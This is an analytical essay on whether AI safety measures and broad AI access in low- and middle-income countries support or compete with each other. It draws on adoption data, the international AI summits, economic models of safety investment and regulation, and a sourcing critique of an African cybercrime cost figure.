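# AI Safety and Broad Access to AI: Whether They Support Each Other or Compete

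## What is in dispute and how the dispute arose

AI safety is the work of making artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. Broad access to AI is the aim of bringing those systems to people who do not yet have them or cannot make much use of them. Most of these people live in countries that the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, which many writers call the Global South or the Global Majority. Many depend on public services such as clinics, schools and welfare offices. Few governments or AI companies would reject either aim, but people disagree about how the two affect each other. Some hold that AI will do poorer populations little good unless money and effort go into making it safe. Others hold that safety requirements keep AI from the people who would gain most from it.

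A hypothetical clinic shows why the question is hard. Suppose a rural health post has one nurse, no doctor within a day's travel, and patients whose language has little written text online. The nurse could start using a medical chatbot on a phone tomorrow. Its developer tested it in English and French, but nobody has tested it in the patients' language. If it works about as well in that language as in English, some patients will go undiagnosed each month that the clinic waits for a test. If it gets doses wrong or mistakes a dangerous symptom for a mild one, there is no doctor nearby to catch the error.

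Both possibilities have some support. In August 2026 Daniel Gerszon Mahler wrote, in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, that the languages of poorer countries have too little presence online, which limits how accurately AI can serve billions of people. Yet clinics in poorer countries already benefit from AI. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, that used the company's model Claude to turn clinic registers in Burkina Faso into digital dashboards. The team found a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. It also found that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the task was easier than the nurse's because staff can check a dashboard against the paper register, while a patient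 has no way to check a dose.

### Investment, requirements and access

"Safety" has two meanings in this dispute, and people often conflate them. *Safety investment* is the money, staff and research devoted to making AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing, safeguards inside a system, and defences in the wider society, such as a health service's ability to notice when advice goes wrong. A *safety requirement* is a condition, set by law, a government or a company, that somebody must meet before releasing or using a system.

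In the clinic, paying ten nurses to grade the chatbot's answers in the local language is safety investment. A health ministry's order that no clinic may use a chatbot until it passes such grading is a safety requirement. Either can exist without the other. A donor may pay for the grading where no order exists. If a ministry issues the order but nobody pays for the grading, the clinic cannot use the chatbot.

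*Access* means being able to obtain, afford and usefully employ an AI system, and a person can fall short on any of these.

- Availability: the developer offers the system where the person lives, to that kind of user, and the person has a device and a connection that can run it.
- Affordability: the person or the clinic can pay for the system, the device and the data.
- Useful employment: the system does something worthwhile for this person, in a language the person speaks, at a task the person has.

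If a free chatbot answers badly in the patients' language, the nurse has an available and affordable tool but still lacks access in the full sense. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* makes a similar distinction, though it uses "access" more narrowly. It says countries differ sharply in how well they turn access into productivity, jobs and better public services, and attributes this to weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. It advises poorer countries to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and to leave building frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose systems) to others.

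### The gap in use

Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of who uses AI, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) in a given period. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that this share was 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the shares for the second half of 2025 at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South.

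Whether the gap is growing depends on how it is measured. It widened from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, which is the increase Microsoft and the press report. But the ratio hardly changed. A working-age person in the North was about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as one in the South in late 2025, and about 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026. Use in the South is growing proportionally almost as fast, but from a lower base.

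The averages also hide large differences between countries. *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), from the Thai news service RYT9, gives Microsoft's second-quarter figures as 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided in part by more than 30 governments and international bodies, judged that adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Income does not fully explain these differences. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, ranked only 21st in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3%. Use grew fastest that quarter in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes Asia's acceleration partly to better AI performance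 in Asian languages. This matters for the clinic because it suggests that people take up AI when it starts to work in their own language.

Microsoft's measure counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who works with AI all day. Anthropic's data come closer to measuring intensity of use, but only for one company's product. Its September 2025 Economic Index compared each country's use of Claude with the level expected from its population. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore, 2.9 times in Canada, 0.36 times in Indonesia, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Per head, Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria. The index excludes people who use a rival product, so it is a poor guide to total AI use, but it ranks these countries in the same order as Microsoft's measure.

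There is a gap inside poorer countries too. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, used five waves of Anthropic's data to estimate which occupations benefit from AI's labour savings. In developing economies, virtually all of the value went to a small group of professionals. A national figure of 13% or 16% may therefore include many programmers and consultants and very few rural nurses. The gap may widen as early users gain experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reported that Anthropic's data on a million conversations from February 2026 indicate that people get better results the longer they have used Claude.

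Some commentators have drawn conclusions that these numbers do not support. When Anthropic published its January 2026 index, the *Financial Times* ran a headline saying that rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. The essay *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the underlying research does not really support that claim. The objection is fair, because a count of users does not measure incomes or health, or explain why some people don't use AI. The World Bank's list of barriers to adoption runs from electricity to institutions, and it includes neither safety requirements nor unsafe AI. Both camps start from the same gap in use, so each needs other evidence that safety affects it.

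### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The dispute took shape at a series of international summits. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. In the closing declaration, the governments stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They were concerned about deliberate misuse, loss of human control and cyberattacks, but also acknowledged wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. They commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

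At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union agreed to the text, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Although the declaration named inclusivity as a goal, all ten countries were rich.

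The tone changed in 2025. The Paris AI Action Summit in February put innovation first. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes large funding commitments and a tendency to treat regulation as a possible barrier to progress. The Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali, Rwanda, the same year, produced the Africa Declaration on AI. According to the paper, the summit focused on what AI could do for development and gave less attention to large-scale risk. This summary is not neutral, because Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan are a party to the dispute and regret the shift.

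African governments had reasons to put development first. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Global Voices' *The AI divide*, an opinion piece, notes that the rule put African countries in a tier with limited access, while most top-tier countries were in the Global North. The Trump administration later dropped the rule. The same piece describes a 2025 conference on AI in Africa where the pressing question was who benefits, on a continent that generates a great deal of data but has 2% of the world's data centres. An audience concerned with that question will not understand talk of "frontier risk" as its British hosts intended.

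India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is the closest thing to an agreed international position on safety and access.

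On access, the signatories recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", so that all countries can develop and use AI for their citizens. They described digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as "prerequisites" for deploying AI. On safety, they declared that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most economic and social benefit from AI. The means they endorsed are mild: "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration never uses the word "safety" and refers instead to security, trust and robustness.

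Both camps can cite this text in their favor. Those who think safety comes first can point to the word "foundational", and those who fear rules can point to "voluntary". The document describes nearly all its initiatives as voluntary, including a "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing testing tools and a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" for sharing basic resources.

Reports of who signed differ because countries kept joining. The count rose from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency that finances rural projects. The list includes the United States, China,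 Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which suggests how little the text demands. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as bringing a lot of investment but few binding commitments. Twelve African countries signed, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt and Rwanda. Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan are not on the list.

Alongside the summits, the United Nations has its own process, in which poorer countries hold most of the seats. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) list its steps in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The General Assembly first passed a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", a title that ties safety to development, and then one on helping countries build AI capacity. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a Global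 Dialogue on AI Governance, and set the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. Zeng and colleagues warn, and the summits confirm, that countries differ in their level of development, capacity to govern AI and priorities for governing it, and that these differences obstruct cooperation.

### The two positions

The *precondition position* is that without safety, AI will either bring poorer populations no benefits or bring benefits smaller than the harm. Wiaterek and colleagues call safety and security "the conditions for sustainable innovation", arguing that poorer states have the fewest resources to absorb a failure. Bengio and colleagues state a milder version, that people must manage AI's risks effectively for it to reach its full potential, because misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote in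 a foreword to their report that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called for fair access to computing power and data. People who take this position usually mean safety investment, and many also want requirements.

The *access position* is that safety requirements, whatever their purpose, delay or block AI where it is needed most, and that countries should first get the technology and regulate it as they learn. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries must first be able to seize the opportunity and take part in the global AI economy. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that other representatives of developing economies cautioned that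 AI governance could stifle progress in emerging markets at an early stage. People who take this position are also concerned about conditions that companies and foreign governments set on access. Anthropic set such a condition in April 2026 when it offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, and an export order did so that June.

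## When safety and access support each other and when they compete

People who say that AI will not help poorer populations unless it is safe may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that safety is a *precondition*, meaning that without it AI brings no benefit or does more harm than good. A weaker claim is that safety and access are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. The weakest is that safety is merely helpful, meaning that it does some good but access would be worth just as much without it. Wiaterek and colleagues make the strongest claim. Bengio and colleagues take a milder position, which is also compatible with safety being only a complement.

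The management scholar Dul explains that a condition is necessary when no other factor can make up for its absence. Usually one factor can offset another, as when an applicant to graduate school makes up for a weak score on one test with a strong score on a second. But if the school sets a minimum for the first test, an applicant who falls below it gains nothing by studying harder for the second. Dul suggests writing necessary conditions as a product, Y = X₁ × X₂ × X₃, because if any factor is zero, the result is zero.

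The car needs some fuel, but it can reach the next village without a full tank. Similarly, someone can accept that a medical chatbot needs some safety and still deny that it needs more than the developer has already built in. Most policy disputes are about whether additional safety is worth its drawbacks, and showing that some safety is necessary doesn't settle that question.

*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how organisations combine practices, follows the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in defining complements as activities where doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. If testing a chatbot in the local language prevents ten serious errors per thousand patients, it prevents ten thousand when the chatbot serves a million, so testing complements access. Guarding the developer's servers against thieves is also helpful,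 but it doesn't complement access, because the danger it reduces is about the same size however many patients the chatbot has.

Safety and access are *rivals* when more of one means less of the other, either because they draw on the same budget or because one blocks the other. They can be rivals and complements at the same time. For example, a ministry's testing may make every chatbot user better off while using money that could have gone to reaching more users.

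### A simple model of net benefit

Let s stand for the effort that goes into safety. A(s) is the number of people who use the system at that level of effort, v is its value to each of them, h(s) is the expected harm per user, and c(s) is the cost of the effort. Harm includes harm to other people, such as the victims of a user who commits fraud. The net benefit is then

N(s) = A(s)(v − h(s)) − c(s)

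The net benefit N is the number of users times the net value per user, so it is zero if either factor is zero, as in Dul's formula. Safety is a precondition if N is zero or negative with no safety effort (s = 0) and positive at some higher s. That can happen because nobody will use an unsafe system, or because the harm per user (h) is at least as large as the value per user (v). Safety and access are also complements in value, because one more user adds v − h, which grows as safety effort reduces h.

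Whether a little more safety effort pays depends on the derivative, the rate at which N changes as s rises:

N′(s) = −A(s)h′(s) + A′(s)(v − h(s)) − c′(s)

The first term is the harm avoided, which is positive because h falls as s rises. The middle term is the value of the users gained or lost, and it can have either sign. The last term is the extra cost. Much of the dispute is about the middle term. People who hold the access position think it is negative and large, while many who hold the precondition position think it is positive because people will not use what they don't trust.

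In a hypothetical example, a system has a million users, v is 10, and a safety measure cuts h from 4 to 1. Before the measure, net benefit is 6 per user, or 6 million in total. Afterwards, it is 9 for each remaining user. If the measure costs nothing, it raises total net benefit as long as it excludes less than a third of users. If it costs 1.5 million, it must exclude less than a sixth.

The break-even share, ignoring cost, is the fall in harm divided by the net value per user after the measure. If the measure cuts harm from 2 to 1, it can exclude at most a ninth of users. If harm started at 12, the system was doing more harm than good, and the measure would be an improvement even if it excluded nearly everyone. The same rule can therefore be right for a chatbot that recommends doses but not for one that drafts letters.

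An average also doesn't show who is excluded. Suppose 800,000 of the million users live in cities and get a value of 7 each, because they have doctors as well. The other 200,000 live in rural areas and get 22 each. The average is still 10. If the measure excludes 200,000 city users, net benefit rises from 6 million to 7.8 million. If it excludes the 200,000 rural users, net benefit falls to 4.8 million, even though the measure excludes only a fifth of users and passes the test on averages. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) warns that overly restrictive access may most affect people from particular socioeconomic backgrounds. However, rural patients like those of the one-nurse clinic may also face more harm than average.

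The model treats v as fixed, though a chatbot that hedges every answer is less useful. It also treats harm as an average that somebody can estimate, but nobody knows h well enough to do that for a very small chance of a catastrophe, so the result then depends almost entirely on a guess.

### Stricter settings and better safeguards

Different ways of making an AI system safer can have very different effects on access. A safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those it judges dangerous, illustrates this. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless.

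| Classifier | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, loose setting | 80 | 29,997 (3%) |
| Old classifier, strict setting | 99 | 199,980 (20%) |
| Better classifier | 99 | 29,997 (3%) |

Tightening the old classifier blocks 19 more malicious requests and 169,983 more harmless ones, or about 8,950 harmless requests for each malicious one. That ratio would be far too high for stopping spam but might be acceptable for preventing biological weapons. The better classifier blocks the same 99 malicious requests as the old one does on its strict setting, but almost 170,000 fewer harmless ones.

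Even the better classifier is wrong nearly every time it blocks a request. Of the 30,096 requests it blocks, 99 are malicious, about one in 300. This is because malicious requests are rare, which also means that small changes in the share of harmless requests blocked affect many people. Not every blocked request loses a user, but a nurse whose questions about doses keep getting blocked will probably stop asking.

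In the model, a stricter setting adds almost nothing to c but reduces A. A better classifier costs money to build but preserves more of A. If a regulator orders developers to stop 99% of malicious requests, they could comply either way, and a developer in a hurry will choose the strict setting. Better classifiers are possible. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining one cut the number of biology requests it diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Even a strict setting can widen access if the alternative is to release nothing until a better classifier is ready.

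### Who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who would pay for safety improvements when one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer. An agency can do this training itself, or the supplier can do it for all of them. The supplier may do too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of what the agencies gain.

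Tsoy finds that a binding minimum safety standard raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits, which might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. A moderate standard for the supplier can increase the industry's total profit by correcting underinvestment in safety. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money. This supports treating safety investment and safety requirements separately, because paying for safety encourages adoption while a strict requirement can discourage it.

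These results come from favourable assumptions. In Tsoy's model, extra safety training never makes the product less useful, so every measure improves the safeguards rather than just making them stricter. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk.

Who has to meet the requirement also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer who builds a general model and a specialist who adapts it, for example for clinics. It shows that a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

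In an example with invented numbers, each party earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount it adds. With no rule, each adds half a unit, so the product reaches a safety of 1 and each party keeps 0.75. If a regulator then orders the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.9, the developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the full amount. The specialist pays 0.81 and keeps 0.09, just enough to stay in business. The developer keeps 0.9, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

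In the full model, the two parties also bargain over revenue, and the backfiring effect still occurs in a wide range of cases. Suitable standards for both parties can raise safety and leave both better off. Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect, which Tsoy attributes to how Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. The result is therefore a warning about one kind of rule, not a general law. But a health ministry that can regulate only the local company adapting a foreign model is in roughly the position Laufer and colleagues describe.

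### When safety brings in users

A can also rise with s, if people avoid a system because they doubt it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread as people copy them. Developers in the model build either a safe product, at extra cost, or an unsafe one, at the risk of a penalty. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or check on the developer at a small cost and stop using an unsafe product. Some users check less often after several good experiences, and the paper defines trust as this reduced checking.

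The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that many people use, and safe products that many people use. The last is stable when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of a safe one. In simulations where the penalty was too small, at 0.1 against a safety cost of 0.5, developers still settled on safe products as long as the cost to users of checking safety was low. When checking cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, developers stopped building safe products and users stopped using their products.

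The outcome with unsafe but popular products is stable when penalties are low and even an unsafe product leaves users better off than having nothing. A patient with no doctor may be in that position. If a chatbot's flawed advice is better than none, the patient keeps using it, so A hardly changes with s and the developer has little commercial reason to improve. Trust encourages developers to make systems safer only where people can afford a way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones and would rather go without than use an unsafe one.

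Requirements can supply some of that information. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator who must approve a product before it goes on sale. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows exactly how good the product is, but the firm can run experiments whose results both can see. The regulator's standard is slightly higher than the quality expected before testing, so the firm has to experiment to win approval and produces more information than it would in a free market. Buyers then face less uncertainty, buy more, and switch more readily to better products.

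In this model, a requirement can raise use even if it hardly improves the products, which challenges the assumption that every rule reduces use. But Carpenter and colleagues say they do not model all the relevant drawbacks of approval, which include delay. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models regulators alongside users and developers, has a similar limit: regulation leads to trustworthy AI and trusting users only if it is not too expensive to carry out.

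### When the budget is fixed

Suppose a health ministry has $5 million for a chatbot and each user costs $5 to reach. As in the earlier example, but now in dollars, each user gets $10 of value and $4 of harm. If the ministry spends everything on reach, it serves a million people at a net value of $6 each, for a total of $6 million. If it first spends $1 million on testing and repairs that cut harm to $1 per user, it reaches only 800,000 people, but each gains $9. The total is then $7.2 million, so testing is worth it even though 200,000 people go without the chatbot.

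If the testing costs $2 million, the ministry reaches 600,000 people and the total falls to $5.4 million. Safety and access are still complements, because testing benefits each user as much as before, but testing is now too expensive for this budget.

Testing is harder to justify for smaller programmes. A ministry with $2 million that pays $1 million for the same testing reaches 200,000 people, for a total of $1.8 million. Without testing it would reach 400,000 people, for a total of $2.4 million. Checking a chatbot in a language costs much the same whether the language has 200,000 speakers or 20 million, so countries with small budgets and small languages have the strongest reason to skip it. Countries that share a language can share the test. If a donor adds money for testing, the ministry doesn't have to choose between testing and reaching more people.

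### How fast to adopt

Economists have also asked whether society should wait for safety before adopting AI widely. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption under four main assumptions. The technology may have very harmful uses, and the harm grows with its capability. Some sectors cannot switch back after adopting it. Society learns about the danger over time, even if no one uses the technology. And firms bear only part of the harm they cause.

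A sector should then adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. In the paper's example, the estimated chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%, and half of the sectors that adopt cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers that estimate, which falls to about 8% after 20 such years. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology grows faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would do more damage.

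Acemoglu and Lensman make the strongest theoretical case for delay, but they say little about poorer populations. They weigh costs and benefits for one representative household, which loses little by waiting if the technology is going to grow quickly anyway. But a patient who dies this year does not share in the growth of later decades. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose letting sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely while holding back the dangerous ones. A clinic could then probably use AI to summarise its registers long before it used AI to set doses. They note that faster adoption can become the best choice if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. Investing in safety would then bring access forward.

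The assumption about learning matters most. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers the case where people discover harms only by using the technology. For example, a system might bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But use reveals whether the system is harmful, so people can keep it only if it is harmless. They then gain 0.6 on average in the second period, which gives early adoption an average net gain of 0.4. If people cannot drop a harmful system, early adoption loses 0.4 on average.

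A nurse can stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice. This supports Gans's argument, but only if somebody records the errors. Without records, the clinic takes the risk and learns nothing from it. Other decisions are harder to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a ministry that has dismissed its triage staff cannot quickly rehire them.

Gans also finds that reducing harm can make early adoption more attractive overall while weakening the case for adopting early in order to learn. If safeguards cut the possible damage in the example from 3 to 2, the total gain from early use rises from 0.4 to 0.8. But the value of learning in time to stop falls from 0.8 to 0.4, because there is less damage to avoid.

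*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends that the regulator cap how fast a technology can scale up and revise the cap as evidence comes in. This gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer knows or wants. The cap also gives people time to reduce harm, for instance through safety research. A health ministry could apply the idea by opening a chatbot to ten clinics, then a hundred, then all of them, using the results at each stage to decide the next. The argument assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, so it is weaker for a tool that clinics can switch off.

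### What evidence would support each view

Showing that safety is a precondition for benefit takes more than a correlation between the two. *Chapter 5 Analysis of necessity*, from a textbook on comparing cases, defines X as necessary for Y if Y does not occur without X. If safety is necessary for large benefits, no project should have large benefits with little safety, so the upper left corner of a graph with safety along the bottom and net benefit up the side should be empty. *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, from a guide to testing such claims, adds that there must be enough cases elsewhere on the graph, or the corner may be empty by chance.

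This test is hard to apply to AI. Nearly all commercial models have had some safety training, so few projects involve almost no safety effort. A project may also look like a counterexample only because nobody counted the patients it harmed. But several well-monitored projects that did a lot of good with almost no safety effort would refute the strong claim, at least for that kind of use.

To show that safety and access are complements, researchers need to vary both. They could give some clinics a standard chatbot and others a version tested in the local language, then open each version to many patients at some clinics and to few at others. If the two are complements, the tested version should add more benefit where many patients can use it. Only observing clinics is less reliable, because well-run clinics may have both more testing and more users. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories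 About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* shows that unobserved differences of this kind can bias several common tests.

The access position needs evidence that a safety requirement, rather than price or electricity supply, kept people from a system that benefits them. The best study would compare similar places where the same model was available but only one had the requirement in force. Researchers would have to count the people excluded, estimate what they lost, and weigh that against the harm the requirement prevented. To show that safety *spending* reduces access, they would instead need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to reaching users. If a donor pays for testing from a research fund that could never have been spent on phones or data for clinics, that spending has not reduced access.

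## The argument that safety is a precondition for wide benefit

In a two-page conference abstract, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) argue that poorer countries do not have to choose between safety and innovation, because spending on safety makes innovation possible. Wiaterek and colleagues made the same case at greater length for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in September 2025. They illustrate it with M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, and Bataan, a Philippine nuclear plant that never operated. The argument has five premises.

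1. AI failures and attacks hurt poorer states more, because those states have fewer resources to absorb a shock.
2. People adopt a technology when they trust it.
3. Their trust depends on safety measures that suit local conditions.
4. Investors prefer countries with clear and stable rules.
5. A country that cannot assess AI systems has to take them as they come, with priorities that somebody else chose.

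The conclusion that poorer countries should treat safety as the foundation of development, and not as an overhead, is stronger than the five premises support. All five could be true of a country that spent nothing on AI safety and still gained a great deal from AI. In that case, safety would be at most a complement to access and not a precondition for it.

The argument also does not settle who has to pay for safety. A country that imports a chatbot benefits from the developer's safety work for free, so the case for poorer countries spending their own money on safety depends on what foreign developers leave undone.

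### What failures cost

Wiaterek and colleagues support the claim about harm by writing that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". The two figures cannot both be right, because together they imply a GDP of about $41 billion for the whole continent, which is less than Kenya's alone. The magazine International Finance puts Africa's GDP at around $2.8 trillion, which would make $4.12 billion about 0.15% of GDP. Ten percent would be $280 billion, or 68 times as much.

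The pairing goes back at least to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report* (2021). INTERPOL credited Serianu, a Kenyan cybersecurity company, with the finding that cybercrime had cut Africa's GDP by more than 10%, at a cost of $4.12 billion in 2021. INTERPOL's footnote cites a news story, *Rights group launches tool to stem cybercrime in Africa* (2021), which Phys.org took from Okoth (2021) at SciDev.Net. Okoth reports Serianu's estimate of $4.12 billion a year but gives no share of GDP. The story appeared in May 2021, so the figure can't be a total for that year.

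One page earlier, INTERPOL's report takes a different statistic from Odonkor's *Unveiling the cost of cybercrime in Africa* (2020), which also contains a better number. It puts Africa's cybercrime losses in 2017 at $3.5 billion and its GDP at $3.3 trillion, which makes the losses just over 0.1% of GDP. Dropping the decimal point would turn "more than 0.10%" into "more than 10%", though this explanation is only a guess.

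The two numbers then appeared together elsewhere. ITWeb Africa's *Africa commits to Lomé Declaration on Cybersecurity* equated them, as Wiaterek and colleagues do. UNECA, the United Nations' economic commission for Africa, gave losses of $4 billion a year and 10% of GDP in consecutive sentences. Wiaterek and Perlo's own reference list includes the World Bank's *A Review of the Economic Costs of Cyber Incidents* (2024), which warns of a "vast variety of unfounded estimates" in this field.

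INTERPOL (2026) gives a still lower figure for cybercrime losses in Africa, $484 million, up from $192 million since 2024. Some losses go unreported, and *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book (Vergara Cobos, 2024), estimates that over 40% of incidents stay undisclosed. But for the 10% figure to be right, INTERPOL would have to be counting only about one in every 580 dollars lost.

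The other figure concerns Costa Rica, where in 2022 criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until somebody pays. The government shut down its tax and customs systems and declared a national emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues put the loss at around 2.4% of annual GDP, as does Vergara Cobos. In *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024) reach a similar estimate by multiplying a loss of $30 million a day by 56 days, which gives about $1.6 billion, or 2.3% of GDP.

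They give no source for the daily loss, and estimates from the time vary widely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy repeated a figure of $38 million a day, which over 56 days would come to about 3% of GDP. According to The Record's *Conti ransomware attack was aimed at destabilizing government transition* (2022), one exporters' union claimed a loss of $200 million in a single day. Aduana News' *Costa Rica reports on the operation of customs* (2022) quotes the head of customs as saying on 25 April that no export container had missed its ship for lack of clearance since emergency procedures began. The customs chief had an interest in saying so, but if trade recovered within days, multiplying one bad day by 56 overstates the loss. The 2.4% is only a reasonable guess at the scale of the damage.

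The damage reached people who depend on public services. A separate ransomware attack hit the public health service, which had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, or 7% of the total, by 6 June, according to Q Costa Rica.

Spending on AI safety would probably not have prevented any of this. The attacks on Costa Rica came months before the release of ChatGPT, and the failure was one of ordinary cybersecurity. In an opinion piece summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Belisario Contreras blamed the country for never carrying out the cybersecurity strategy it had drawn up five years before.

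AI now plays a larger part in such crimes. INTERPOL surveyed 36 African countries and reports that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent. A government that trains its police or backs up its tax records is therefore also protecting itself against AI-assisted attacks. But such spending is worthwhile whether or not the country adopts AI, because a fraudster abroad can use a chatbot against people who have never used one. The threat is a reason to invest in cybersecurity, but it does not show that AI will fail to help a country whose cybersecurity is poor.

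The World Bank's research offers better evidence than either headline figure. Vergara Cobos and colleagues compiled more than 10,000 disclosed incidents in 190 countries and found that, in low- and middle-income countries, more incidents are associated with lower GDP per person. Vergara Cobos calculates that a developing country that cut its major incidents from about 50 to 7 over a decade could raise its GDP per person by 1.5%. The underlying paper describes the result more cautiously, as a correlation. A badly run state may have both weak computer security and a weak economy.

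The same team compared industries to test more directly whether stronger government commitments to cybersecurity cause growth. Industries that attract many attacks, such as manufacturing, grew faster in countries with stronger commitments. Construction and farming, which attract few, did worse in those countries. Because the method removes each country's average growth, it shows which industries gained relative to others but not whether the whole economy grew faster.

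These numbers don't measure the difference between poor and rich states, which the premise is about. Vergara Cobos attributes only about 30% of disclosed incidents to developing countries, though she expects each to do more damage there. Weak institutions make that plausible. In a survey by INTERPOL (2025), 90% of African countries reported that their police or prosecutors needed significant improvement to deal with cybercrime. Orembo (2026) reports in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI also concluded that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. The panel cited structural weaknesses, little domestic infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology.

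So poorer states probably do suffer more when AI fails. But, as with the rural nurse's patients, the conditions that make a failure worse often also make a success more valuable. We can't tell from the premise alone which effect is larger.

### Whether distrust holds adoption back

Wiaterek and Perlo write that AI's adoption and usefulness depend on trust, and that trust depends on "contextualized safety guardrails". But in surveys, people in poorer countries report more trust in AI than people in rich countries do, which suggests that distrust is not what keeps poorer countries from using it.

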